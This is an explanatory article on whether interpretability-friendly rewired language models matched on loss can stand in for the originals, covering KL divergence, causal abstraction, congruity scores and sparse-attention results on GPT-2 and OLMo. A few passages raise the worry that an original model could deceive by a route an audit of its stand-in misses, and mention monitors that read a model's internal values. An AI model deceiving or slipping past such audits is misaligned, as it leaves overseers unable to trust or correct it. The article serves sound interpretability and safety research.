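# Can a model rewired for interpretability, and matched to the original on loss, stand in for it?

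## Rewired models and the loss they are matched on

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network computes its output by examining its inner parts as well as its behaviour. They most want to explain large language models, whose inner parts are very hard to interpret. Some researchers first change the network by cutting most of the connections in its attention layers, removing its normalisation layers, forcing nearly all of its weights to zero, or replacing some layers with wider, sparser copies. They then measure the average prediction error and, if it has hardly changed, study the altered network in place of the original.

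The *original model* is the trained network that researchers want to learn about. A *rewired model* is an altered version of it, or a new network, trained so that its workings are easier to follow. A rewired model serves as a *stand-in* when researchers study it to draw conclusions about the original.

Suppose a team finds three attention heads in a rewired model that pick out the subject of a sentence. Even if the rewired model predicts text about as well as the original, the team can't conclude that the original uses the same three heads, because two networks can produce the same output by different internal steps. The rewired model may contain machinery that the original lacks, or lack machinery that the original has. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call this the proxy fidelity problem and give an example from AI safety. If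 auditors look for a deception mechanism in the rewired model and find none, the original may still deceive by another route.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that an explanation drawn from a substitute explains the substitute first, and holds for the original only if the substitute is faithful. The paper compares such substitutes to model organisms, the flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other species. The comparison is fair, because biologists do learn about people from mice, but many drugs that work in mice don't work in people.

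Papers on rewired models differ in how much they claim. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers its altered networks as possible proxies for the originals, but warns that the internals are similar, not the same. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) says only that it would be valuable to gain confidence that its sparse networks work like ordinary ones. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) goes further and suggests, after making its models' attention sparse, that much of the computation in transformer attention is redundant. Matched loss alone can't establish this about ordinary transformers, because a network may have been using a connection before it learned to manage without it.

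### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The loss on a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

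If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.9, its losses on them are 0.693, 2.996 and 0.105 nats, with a mean of 1.265. The mean over a whole dataset is the cross-entropy per token, or *aggregate loss*. People often convert it to perplexity by raising *e* to that power. Here the perplexity is about 3.5, so the model does as well on average as one that divides its probability equally among three and a half tokens each time. If one model's loss is 0.03 nats higher than another's, its perplexity is about 3% higher, and a gap of 0.1 nats makes it about 10.5% higher.

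A model's loss depends on the dataset used to measure it. For the smallest version of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, Baroni and colleagues measured 3.10 nats on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 2.85 on The Pile, another text collection. Draye and colleagues, who use passages of only 64 tokens, give 3.48 for the same model on OpenWebText. A rewired model is *loss-matched* if its aggregate loss equals the original's within some tolerance, so the description is incomplete unless it includes the tolerance and the dataset, and preferably the passage length.

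Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. To compare everything two models predict at one point in a text, researchers use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For an original with probabilities *P* and a rewired model with probabilities *Q*, it is the sum over all tokens of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For example, if the next word is "small", the original might give "small" 0.5, "tiny" 0.3 and "little" 0.2, while the rewired model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Both have a loss of 0.693 nats on this token, but because they differ on "tiny" and "little", the KL divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.04 nats. The KL divergence still compares only outputs and does not directly show how either network produced them.

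### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream after any layer equals the initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

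Two kinds of component do the adding. An *attention head* moves information between positions. At every position it computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well one position's query matches the key at each position it can draw on, and a softmax turns those scores into weights. The head then adds the weighted sum of the values to the first position. In GPT-style models a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The weights can be tiny, but softmax never makes them exactly zero, so every permitted pair of positions remains a channel for information. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, and a passage of 64 tokens has 2,080 permitted pairs, so a few sentences of text involve roughly 300,000 channels.

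An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector out into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result back down to the width of the stream. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information across the text, while the MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts.

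Then there is LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before each of these components and once more before the logits. It subtracts the vector's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies learned constants γ and β to each entry:

LN(*x*) = γ(*x* − μ)/σ + β

Everything in this formula can be folded into the neighbouring weights except the division by σ, because σ depends on the whole vector. If one head adds something large to the stream, σ rises, and the contribution of every other component shrinks at the next LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues point out that each component affects almost every later one through this scale. Analysts usually treat σ as a constant, which makes the analysis tractable but introduces an error.

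### Why trained networks are hard to read

The steps that a trained network follows come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts the weights until the loss is low, and nothing in it rewards a simple procedure. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a lay account of the work by Gao and colleagues, describes the usual result, in which each neuron connects to thousands of others and most seem to perform many distinct functions.

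Two problems compound each other. The first is that a single behaviour is spread over many components. Draye and colleagues note that even seemingly simple tasks may involve hundreds of attention heads and MLP layers with intertwined contributions. The second is that each component serves many concepts. A neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, so even a full record of when it fires is not enough to label it.

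A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more at nearly right angles. A network could therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and tolerating a little interference. Gao and colleagues describe a dense network, one with almost all its weights nonzero, as an approximation of a much larger sparse network in which the concepts would be untangled. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

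### Circuits and the experiments that test them

A *mechanism* is the sequence of internal steps by which a network turns an input into an output. A *circuit* is a proposed mechanism for a particular behaviour, made up of some of the network's components and some of the connections between them. Barez and colleagues describe the standard example, in which a model given the sequence A B C A B should predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, the circuit consists of two attention heads. A head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the second B, a head in the second layer matches B against that trace, attends to C, and raises the logit for C.

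The basic test is *ablation*, which means replacing a component's activity with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and observing the effect on the output. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives ablating everything else. The choice of replacement matters because zero may be a value the component never normally takes. Gao and colleagues use the average over the training data. Circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and according to the survey by Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* documents that a circuit can also be small and readable but misrepresent the model it came from.

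*Activation patching* is a more targeted version of the same idea. One of the tasks that Gao and colleagues use is to predict whether a string in Python code closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An experimenter can prepare two prompts that differ only in the opening mark, run the network on both, and record the activity of every component. She then repeats the first run with one head's activity copied from the second, and the rest of the network computes as normal. The measure is usually the difference between the logits of the two candidate answers. If this difference was 4 in favour of the double mark and falls to 1 after the patch, the head has a causal effect of 3 on the choice. If it stays at 4, either the head carries no relevant information or another part of the network compensates for the change. The second possibility is a problem because large networks often have redundant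 pathways.

### Four kinds of rewiring

Each of the four alterations removes a different obstacle to reading the network.

**Sparse attention.** Draye and colleagues take a trained model and put a gate, either open or shut, on every channel between two positions. They then train the model further, penalizing open gates while holding the loss to a target near the original's.

Baroni and colleagues remove LayerNorm by replacing its varying σ with a fixed number, the average σ at the time of removal. Removing every LayerNorm at once breaks the model, so they remove one at a time and fine-tune after each.

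**Weight-sparse models.** Gao and colleagues train new transformers and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

A **transcoder** is a wide layer trained to predict another layer's output from that layer's input, with only a few of its units active at a time. Barez and colleagues describe a cross-layer variety, whose units can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. Replacing all the MLP layers with these transcoders gives a complete rewired model that keeps the original's attention.

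| Rewiring | What changes | Starts from the original's weights? | What training keeps close to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Most channels between positions shut | Yes | The loss, through an explicit target |
| LayerNorm removal | Division by a varying σ becomes division by a constant | Yes | Nothing directly; fine-tuning brings the loss back down |
| Weight-sparse model | Nearly all weights are zero | No | Nothing, unless the builders tie it to a particular original |
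| Transcoders | Sparse layers take the place of MLP layers | Partly: attention stays, the new layers start fresh | The outputs of the MLP layers |

The third column matters for applying findings from the rewired model to the original. After sparse attention training or LayerNorm removal, each head in the rewired model descends from a particular head in the original, so an experimenter can compare the two directly, even if further training has changed what the head does. Weight-sparse models have no such pairing, because Gao and colleagues compare them with dense models of about the same loss that were trained separately. To connect a sparse model to a particular dense one, they train *bridges*, maps that translate the activity of one network into that of the other at each layer.

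## Deciding what has to be the same

A researcher who wants to use a rewired model as a stand-in should first write down the claim she hopes to make about the original. The two models can be much less alike if the claim is "it predicts web text about as well as the rewired model" than if it is "it finds the subject of a sentence with these three attention heads".

### Five levels of sameness

1. **Equal aggregate loss.** The two models are loss-matched on a named dataset.
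2. **Equal predictions input by input.** At every position in that dataset, both models give nearly the same probability to every token, so the KL divergence is close to zero everywhere and not only on average.
3. **Equal behaviour off-distribution.** The predictions also agree on inputs of a kind that the dataset lacks, such as another language or prompts that an attacker wrote.
4. **Equivalent representations.** A simple map, usually a linear one, turns one network's internal activity on any input into the other network's activity on that input, and a second map goes back.
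5. **Equivalent mechanism.** The two networks go through the same steps, so changing a step in one has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the other.

Loss on a given dataset depends only on a model's predictions, so two models that make the same predictions have the same loss. But models with the same loss can make different predictions, because one can do worse on some inputs and make up for it on others. Even models that make exactly the same predictions on one dataset may differ on other inputs.

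The last two levels concern the inside of the network, and networks with equivalent representations may still have different mechanisms. Researchers often look for information in a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's activity. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe can detect a property with perfect accuracy even if the network ignores that property. Two networks could therefore carry the same information but use it differently.

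Two models can match at any of these levels for one behaviour but not for another. If they close quotation marks by the same steps, that is no evidence that they do arithmetic by the same steps.

### Same outputs, different steps

Bubble sort and a counting method can both sort the list 3, 1, 2. Bubble sort goes through the list from left to right and swaps neighbours if the left one is larger. It swaps 3 with 1, then 3 with 2, which gives 1, 2, 3 after one pass. It still makes a second pass, because some lists of three need one. The counting method places each number by counting how many others are smaller. Two are smaller than 3, so 3 goes third. None is smaller than 1 and one is smaller than 2, so they go first and second. Both methods return the same answer on every list of three different numbers, so no test of inputs and outputs on these lists can tell them apart.

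An experimenter who interferes with the steps can tell the two programs apart. If she blocks bubble sort's first swap, the first pass leaves 3, 1, 2 unchanged and the second pass sorts it. If she changes the count for 3 from two to zero, the counting method puts 3 in first place, where 1 also goes, and no later step repairs the error. Someone who had studied only bubble sort would be wrong to expect the counting method to recover from an error.

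In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to LIME, a popular method that explains a network's prediction by fitting a simple model to its outputs on similar inputs. LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically, even if they work differently inside. As a stand-in for the network, the simple model can support claims about the network's behaviour on similar inputs but not about its internal steps.

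### Differences that only relabel the network

Some differences between networks don't count, because they only rename the parts. The neurons in an MLP layer have no natural order. If an engineer swaps two of them and moves their incoming and outgoing weights along with them, the layer adds up the same terms in a different order. Rescaling can be just as harmless. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling everything that goes into a ReLU neuron doubles its activity, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. (GPT-2 uses a smoother function, for which this is not exact.)

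Rotations are harder to spot. A rotation mixes the entries of a vector, but the model's output stays the same if every component that writes the vector applies the rotation and every component that reads it undoes it. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small model that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees before storing them, so (1, 1) becomes (1.28, 0.60) and (1, 0) becomes (0.94, −0.34). The next step undoes the rotation and checks whether the two numbers add up to 2. Neither stored number represents either input, but the model still only adds the two inputs and checks the total. Someone comparing it unit by unit with an unrotated version would wrongly conclude that the two work differently.

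This freedom has limits, because the nonlinear function inside an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' activity generally changes what the layer computes. Whether separately trained networks differ only by a rotation is an empirical question.

### Causal abstraction

A test of mechanism must be unaffected by relabelling but still detect real differences. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues propose as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, does this by comparing a network with a human-readable algorithm.

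1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from the others.
2. Choose an *alignment*. This assigns each variable its own group of neurons, or of directions after a rotation, and translates the group's activity into a value of the variable. Neurons that belong to no group are left out of the comparison.
3. Pick a base input and a source input, and patch one group's activity from the source run into the base run. Geiger and colleagues call this an *interchange intervention*.
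4. Make the matching change in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the algorithm's and the network's outputs agree. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if the two agree on both outputs and intermediate variables under every intervention that the alignment covers. A researcher can compare an original model with a rewired one by testing the same algorithm against both, or by using the rewired model in place of the algorithm.

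Geiger and colleagues work through a small task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and answers True if they are equal. In one example, the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. The source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), where only the second pair matches. If the experimenter copies the value of "the second pair matches" from the source into the base run, both variables are true and the algorithm answers True. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so each variable can be tested on 6,561 combinations of base and source. The team built a network by hand to follow this algorithm, and its answer matched the algorithm's on all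 of them.

A rival network with two hidden units also gets all 81 inputs right. One unit switches on if both pairs match, the other if neither does, and the network answers True if either unit is on. But exactly one pair matches in the base and exactly one in the source, so both units are off in both runs. Patching either unit therefore changes nothing, and the answer stays False where the algorithm's becomes True. Each pair either matches or doesn't, which gives four cases for the base and four for the source. If the experimenter treats either hidden unit as "the second pair matches" and tries all sixteen combinations, the rival gives the same answer as the algorithm in nine, or 56%, which is little better than a coin toss.

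A network that learns the task by training is harder to judge, because its weights don't show which algorithm it follows. Geiger and colleagues report that a search can find a rotation of its hidden activity under which the obvious algorithm fits. But a match is weaker evidence when the search may use more complicated mappings between the activity and the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if any mapping is allowed, then under mild assumptions a network can count as implementing an algorithm regardless of how it computes its outputs.

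### Interpretive equivalence

Causal abstraction also needs a candidate algorithm, and nobody can write one down for predicting the next word of arbitrary text. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to do without one. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test checks whether two networks share an interpretation without identifying it.

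The procedure starts by making variants of each network. The experimenter ablates components that have no effect on the task, which should leave the mechanism intact. She then measures how well a linear map translates between network A's activity and that of its own variant, and how well one translates between A and B. If A and B share a mechanism, B should be the closer match about as often as the variant. If the variant is nearly always closer, B probably works differently. She repeats the comparison from B's side, and does the whole thing over *n* rounds. If the variant wins *s* of the 2*n* comparisons, the score, called congruity, is

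congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

With ten rounds, 11 wins out of 20 give a congruity of 0.9, and 19 wins give 0.1.

Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates by comparing or counting. They made 100 networks for each, all with at least 96% accuracy. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups, so the score also reflected similarity between related algorithms.

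Sun and Toneva then tested ordinary language models on a task called indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to name Mary. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting a Pythia model with 160 million parameters would be enough to understand one with 2.8 billion. This treats the smaller model as a stand-in for the larger one, with better support than matched loss would give. But the result covers a single task, and the experimenters relied on the earlier circuit studies to know which components they could safely ablate. They did not compare a rewired model with its original.

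They also prove a bound in each direction. If the two networks' activity differs more than their outputs and the quality of the representations can explain, their mechanisms can't be equivalent. Similar activity is weaker evidence that the mechanisms are equivalent, particularly when the interpretation is so loose that very different networks could implement it.

That looseness affects both accounts. Sun and Toneva prove that if two networks count as equivalent whenever *some* description fits both, then any two networks with equal outputs are equivalent, because "takes in the input and produces the right output" fits both. Similarly, bubble sort and the counting method are the same if described as "sorts the list", but different if described in terms of swaps and counts. A claim that two networks use the same mechanism is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a level of detail, just as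 a claim that their losses match is incomplete unless it specifies a tolerance.

### Whether the mechanism matters if the behaviour is the same

Some interpretability researchers care about an unfaithful circuit only when it leads to wrong predictions about off-distribution behaviour. Others hold that faithfulness requires more, because two networks can produce the same output on every possible input and still work differently. The disagreement arose over a cross-layer transcoder that had collapsed a toy network's two-step computation into one step without losing accuracy.

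Suppose the original model does long multiplication, while the rewired model has memorised the product of every pair of two-digit numbers. Their answers match on all two-digit problems but differ on three-digit ones. Anyone who had studied the rewired model would make false predictions about the original, so both camps would reject the rewired model as a stand-in.

Suppose instead that the rewired model multiplies by repeated addition and never makes a mistake. For 23 × 14, the original computes 92 and 230 and adds them. The rewired model adds up 14 twenty-three times, and its running total is never 92 or 230. Both get 322, and they agree on every other pair of numbers too. If we only want to predict answers, the difference is harmless and the behavioural camp is right. But the stricter standard is right for an engineer who is building a monitor to read the 92, or who wants to know what happens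 when the original loses its ability to carry digits, because the rewired model is no use to her for either task.

The behavioural standard is also hard to apply, because nobody can run two language models on every off-distribution input, and an auditor worried about deception doesn't know which inputs would trigger it. One reason to study mechanisms is to predict behaviour on untried inputs. So even a researcher who cares only about behaviour will often need evidence about mechanism, though she can stop once her predictions are good enough for her purpose.

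### Three uses of a rewired model

How much a researcher has to prove also depends on what she wants the rewired model for. If she wants it to stand in for the original, she has to show that the two models are the same in the ways her claim requires.

She may instead want to study the rewired model for its own sake, or use it as a test bed. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Its neurons are unusually easy to describe. Given a written description of a neuron, another language model could tell which texts activate it with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a conventional model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The conventional model is used only for comparison here, so findings about the rewired model don't have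 to hold for it.

Since the sparse model's active units are known, the team could check whether interpretability tools recover them. A transcoder's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct a layer's output without seeing its input, scored 0.47. These findings are solid for this model, but advice to prefer transcoders on ordinary language models needs separate evidence. The test may favor the transcoder because it has exactly the form of the sparse layer it had to imitate, which an ordinary MLP layer doesn't have.

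If people deploy the interpretable model instead of the opaque one, findings no longer need to carry over between them. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs argue for this with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. They argue that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing ensures that a later explanation will match what the network uses. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds find different features, and many ablations put a network into states that never occurred in training. Even a faithful explanation would describe only one of the many equally good networks that training could have produced.

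Their remedy is to train the explanation into the model, without using a second model. Steerling-8B has a layer of concepts between the transformer and the output, many of them with human-readable labels. The logit of each token is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. If "cooking" contributes 2.0 to the logit of "oven", other concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.5, the logit is 4.0, and removing the cooking contribution lowers it to 2.0.

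The guarantee is narrow. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. Some of the concepts have no human label, and an ordinary transformer still computes how active each concept is. An auditor could learn which concepts contributed to a particular answer, but not whether the transformer contains a mechanism for deception.

The concept layer also made models slightly less capable, by an amount that did not grow across training runs spanning a thousandfold range of compute. The finished model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 48.2 to 67.3% for six older open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set, well behind the 51.7 to 55.4% of the three best models in that comparison. These benchmarks can't separate the effect of the interpretable design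 from the effect of less training, so the scaling runs are better evidence. For a deployed model, comparing losses measures how much performance users give up but provides no evidence about how another network works.

| Claim | Sameness needed between rewired model and original |
|---|---|
| The original predicts this kind of text about as well as the rewired model | Equal aggregate loss |
| The original makes the same mistake on this prompt | Equal predictions input by input, at least on that prompt |
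| The original will refuse a kind of request that nobody has tested | Equal behaviour off-distribution |
| The original's activity carries information about whether a sentence is in the past tense | Equivalent representations |
| The original closes quotation marks by means of this circuit | Equivalent mechanism for that behaviour, at the circuit's level of detail |
| Switching off this head in the original will stop the behaviour | Equivalent mechanism, including the response to ablation |
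| The original contains no mechanism for deception | Equivalent mechanism across the whole network |
| A sparse model can do this task with a dozen neurons | None, because the claim is about the rewired model |
| This concept raised the probability of the deployed model's answer | None, if the deployed model is the one under study |

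## Rewiring attention while holding the loss fixed

Of the four rewirings, sparse attention training ties the rewired model to the original's loss most explicitly, because the loss target is part of the training problem. Draye and colleagues motivate the method with toy transformers that add two-digit numbers. An ordinary transformer gets the sums right but spreads information about every digit across every position. Another, trained with a penalty on open channels, also adds correctly and is easy to read. In its first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the digits to be added, and in its second layer, the model attends to the carry only when there is one.

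Doing this to an existing language model requires a way to shut channels completely and a way to keep the model's predictions good while the channels close.

### A gate on every channel

In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) designed the gate for a model that predicts how objects in a scene will move. For example, two billiard balls that are far apart can't affect each other, so the channel between them should stay shut until they are about to collide.

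The gate *A* between positions *i* and *j* is a random draw. Its probability of being open depends on the head's score for the pair, the query at *i* times the key at *j*:

*A*ᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(sigmoid(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ))

The sigmoid function turns any score into a probability, close to 1 for large positive scores and close to 0 for large negative ones. The head computes its usual softmax weights, multiplies each by 1 or 0 according to the gate, and sums the values using the resulting weights.

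Suppose a position can attend to three others, with scores of 4, 0 and −4. The gates are open with probabilities 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02. The softmax weights are much more even, at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, because the scores are first divided by the square root of the key length, and that square root is 8 in the smallest GPT-2. If only the first gate is open, the head adds 0.51 times the first value, without scaling the weight back up to 1.

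Training penalizes the expected number of open channels, which is the sum of the probabilities, here 1.5. A random draw has no gradient, so the builders use a standard smooth approximation to it. The architecture is otherwise unchanged, so a builder can load the original's weights directly. Some gates shut at random at the start, but the model recovers its performance within a small number of steps.

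The gate and the softmax weight depend on the same score, so training generally can't close a channel without also changing how the head weighs positions. Information can also travel indirectly, from one position to a second in one layer and then to a third in the next. Lei and colleagues therefore penalize the number of paths through the whole network. Draye and colleagues penalize the open gates in each layer, so in their models one word can still influence another through a third when the gate between them is shut.

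### Training against a loss target

The obvious way to use the penalty is to add it to the loss with a fixed weight, but Lei and colleagues found their model sensitive to that weight. If the penalty is too strong, the model collapses to having no connections at all. They turned the problem round and minimized the number of connections subject to a limit on the loss. Draye and colleagues do the same for language models:

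minimize the expected number of open channels, subject to cross-entropy ≤ τ

Here τ is the target loss. Training handles the limit with a multiplier λ, which sets how much the loss counts against the channels:

expected open channels + λ(cross-entropy − τ)

Training updates the model's weights to lower this expression and updates λ to raise it. In the simplest version, each step changes λ by a learning rate times the gap between the loss and the target. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Draye and colleagues use for GPT-2 and a target of 3.50, a loss of 3.60 would raise λ by 0.01, making prediction count for more, while a loss of 3.45 would lower λ by 0.005, making closing gates count for more. When the loss of their larger model spiked about 100,000 steps into training, the pressure on the channels eased automatically until the model recovered.

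Under this rule the loss settles at the target. If the loss falls below the target, the pressure to close gates grows until the loss rises back to it. A matched loss at the end of training therefore shows that the optimisation worked, and the actual result is the number of channels left open.

Draye and colleagues also describe an optional term, the KL divergence between the original's predictions and the rewired model's. They use it to keep the model's behaviour from changing, and found that it also made training more stable. It is stricter than the loss target because it covers the whole prediction. Their table of training settings doesn't list a weight for this term, so it is hard to tell how strongly it constrained the models.

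### What the sparse models can still do

The experiments cover the smallest GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original's loss in nats (perplexity) | 3.48 (32.5) | 2.25 (9.5) |
| Target loss in nats (perplexity) | 3.50 (33.1) | 2.29 (9.9) |
| Rise in perplexity that the target allows | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Passage length in tokens | 64 | 512 |
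| Channels left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their targets. In GPT-2, 0.22% is about 660 of the roughly 300,000 channels in a 64-token passage. That is about ten per position across all 144 heads, so most heads move nothing at most positions.

The sparse OLMo scored close to the original on several standard benchmarks. To check performance on longer texts, Draye and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on five billion tokens, one with the gates and one without. On two tests of finding a planted item in a long text, the ordinary copy scored 91.8% and 92.5%, and the sparse copy scored 91.9% and 92.2%. The comparison is well designed because both copies had the same extra training. But the tests suit a sparse model, since finding one item may need only a few channels.

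The GPT-2 comparison has no such control, so its tolerance of 0.02 nats is less strict than it looks. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a private collection of web pages, which outsiders reconstructed as OpenWebText. On longer passages, ordinary fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers GPT-2's loss on that dataset from about 3.1 nats to about 2.85. The sparse GPT-2 trained on OpenWebText for 1.2 million steps, but its target loss came from the original GPT-2, which had no such training. The new data could therefore have lowered its loss by as much as closing gates raised it. The effect of sparsity on loss should be measured against an ordinary GPT-2 with the same extra training, and that gap could be much more than 0.02 nats. This matters less for OLMo, which trained on its own original dataset.

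### Smaller circuits

Rewiring attention this way is meant to make circuits easier to find. In one of the tasks, the prompt is "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", and the model should prefer the endings 64 to 99 over 00 to 63. A second prompt replaces 1363 with 1301. Draye and colleagues patch activations between the two prompts to rank the components by their effect on the preference. They then keep only the top components, freeze the rest, and count how many they need to retain 90% of the preference.

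GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy a string of letters, and its sparse version needed 9. Most of the nine show the clean pattern of an induction head, in which each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer channels (which the paper calls edges).

The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in channels. Only about 660 channels are open in the sparse GPT-2 on a 64-token passage, so no circuit in it can use more than that. The gates limit the number of heads less directly, although a few heads seem to have shut down completely.

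These counts come from ranking the components separately for each prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) warns that a circuit's agreement with the full model on a single prompt is little evidence that the two follow similar algorithms, because very different functions can have the same value at one point. Draye and colleagues repeated the count with one ranking per task and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models. It is less certain whether each small circuit is the mechanism of its own model.

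They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and traced how units influence one another through attention. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carry 80% of the influence of "large" on the answer "small" in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original.

### Overlap with the original's circuits

A researcher who finds those five heads will want to know if they do the same job in GPT-2. An appendix to the paper has related evidence from two other tasks, naming the indirect object and the year task. For each task, Draye and colleagues list the most important heads in each model and find that the models' lists share 40 to 50% of their members.

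How good a 40% overlap is depends on the length of the lists, which the paper doesn't give. Two random lists of 10 heads out of 144 would share 7% on average, so 40% would be strong evidence of common structure. But if each list had 61 heads, the size of GPT-2's copying circuit, random lists would share 42% on average, and 40% would be almost no evidence.

For each sparse head, the team counted the open channels and took the same number of the strongest attention weights in the corresponding original head. Over 300 passages, 5 to 10% of the open channels matched these weights, compared with a baseline of 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. So a sparse head keeps some resemblance to the head it came from, but at least 90% of its open channels are not among the original head's strongest.

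Part of that mismatch probably comes from how the two models treat the first token of a passage. In the later layers of GPT-2, a large share of attention goes to this token, whatever it is. One common explanation is that softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move must still put its weight somewhere. A gated head can shut all its gates instead. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer on. Someone who studied only the sparse model would wrongly conclude that GPT-2's later layers ignore the first token.

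Draye and colleagues write that they do not aim to preserve the original's circuit, and that they expect making attention sparse to change it. On their account, the sparse model keeps part of the original's structure and reorganizes the rest, so it is more than a pruned copy.

They also report evidence that GPT-2 itself may not have the redundancy they suggest. Keeping only the few strongest weights at each position in a trained model makes its performance break down. This cut is cruder than theirs because it keeps the same number of connections everywhere, but the result still suggests that the trained model relied on many of its weaker connections.

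The sparse model shows that GPT-2's architecture can predict short passages of web text at a loss of 3.50 with about ten open channels per position. It also narrows the heads a researcher would test in the original from 144 to a short list, though each one still needs its own ablation or patching experiment in GPT-2. Low overlap doesn't by itself prove that the mechanisms differ, since another head may have taken over the same step.

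### The missing control

The overlap figures can't separate the effect of closing gates from the effect of 1.2 million steps of training. That would require fine-tuning GPT-2 on the same passages for the same number of steps without the penalty, and comparing its heads with the original's in the same way. If that copy shared 90% of its important heads with the original, the gates would be responsible for most of the change, but if it shared 50%, further training or noise in the rankings would be enough to explain the result.

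The closest evidence suggests that ordinary fine-tuning changes circuits less. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the indirect object task. The heads in the original circuit kept their functions, which became stronger, and some new heads took on the same functions. The original circuit alone accounted for about 80% of the new circuit's preference for the right name after one pass through the data, and 98% after a hundred passes. They also report similar circuits in copies of GPT-2 trained on encyclopedia text, instructions or mathematics.

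But a hundred passes over their 6,360 sentences come to 636,000 examples, while the sparse GPT-2 was trained on roughly 300 million passages. They also searched for circuits largely by hand, following the method used to find the original circuit, which makes it easier to find the same roles again.

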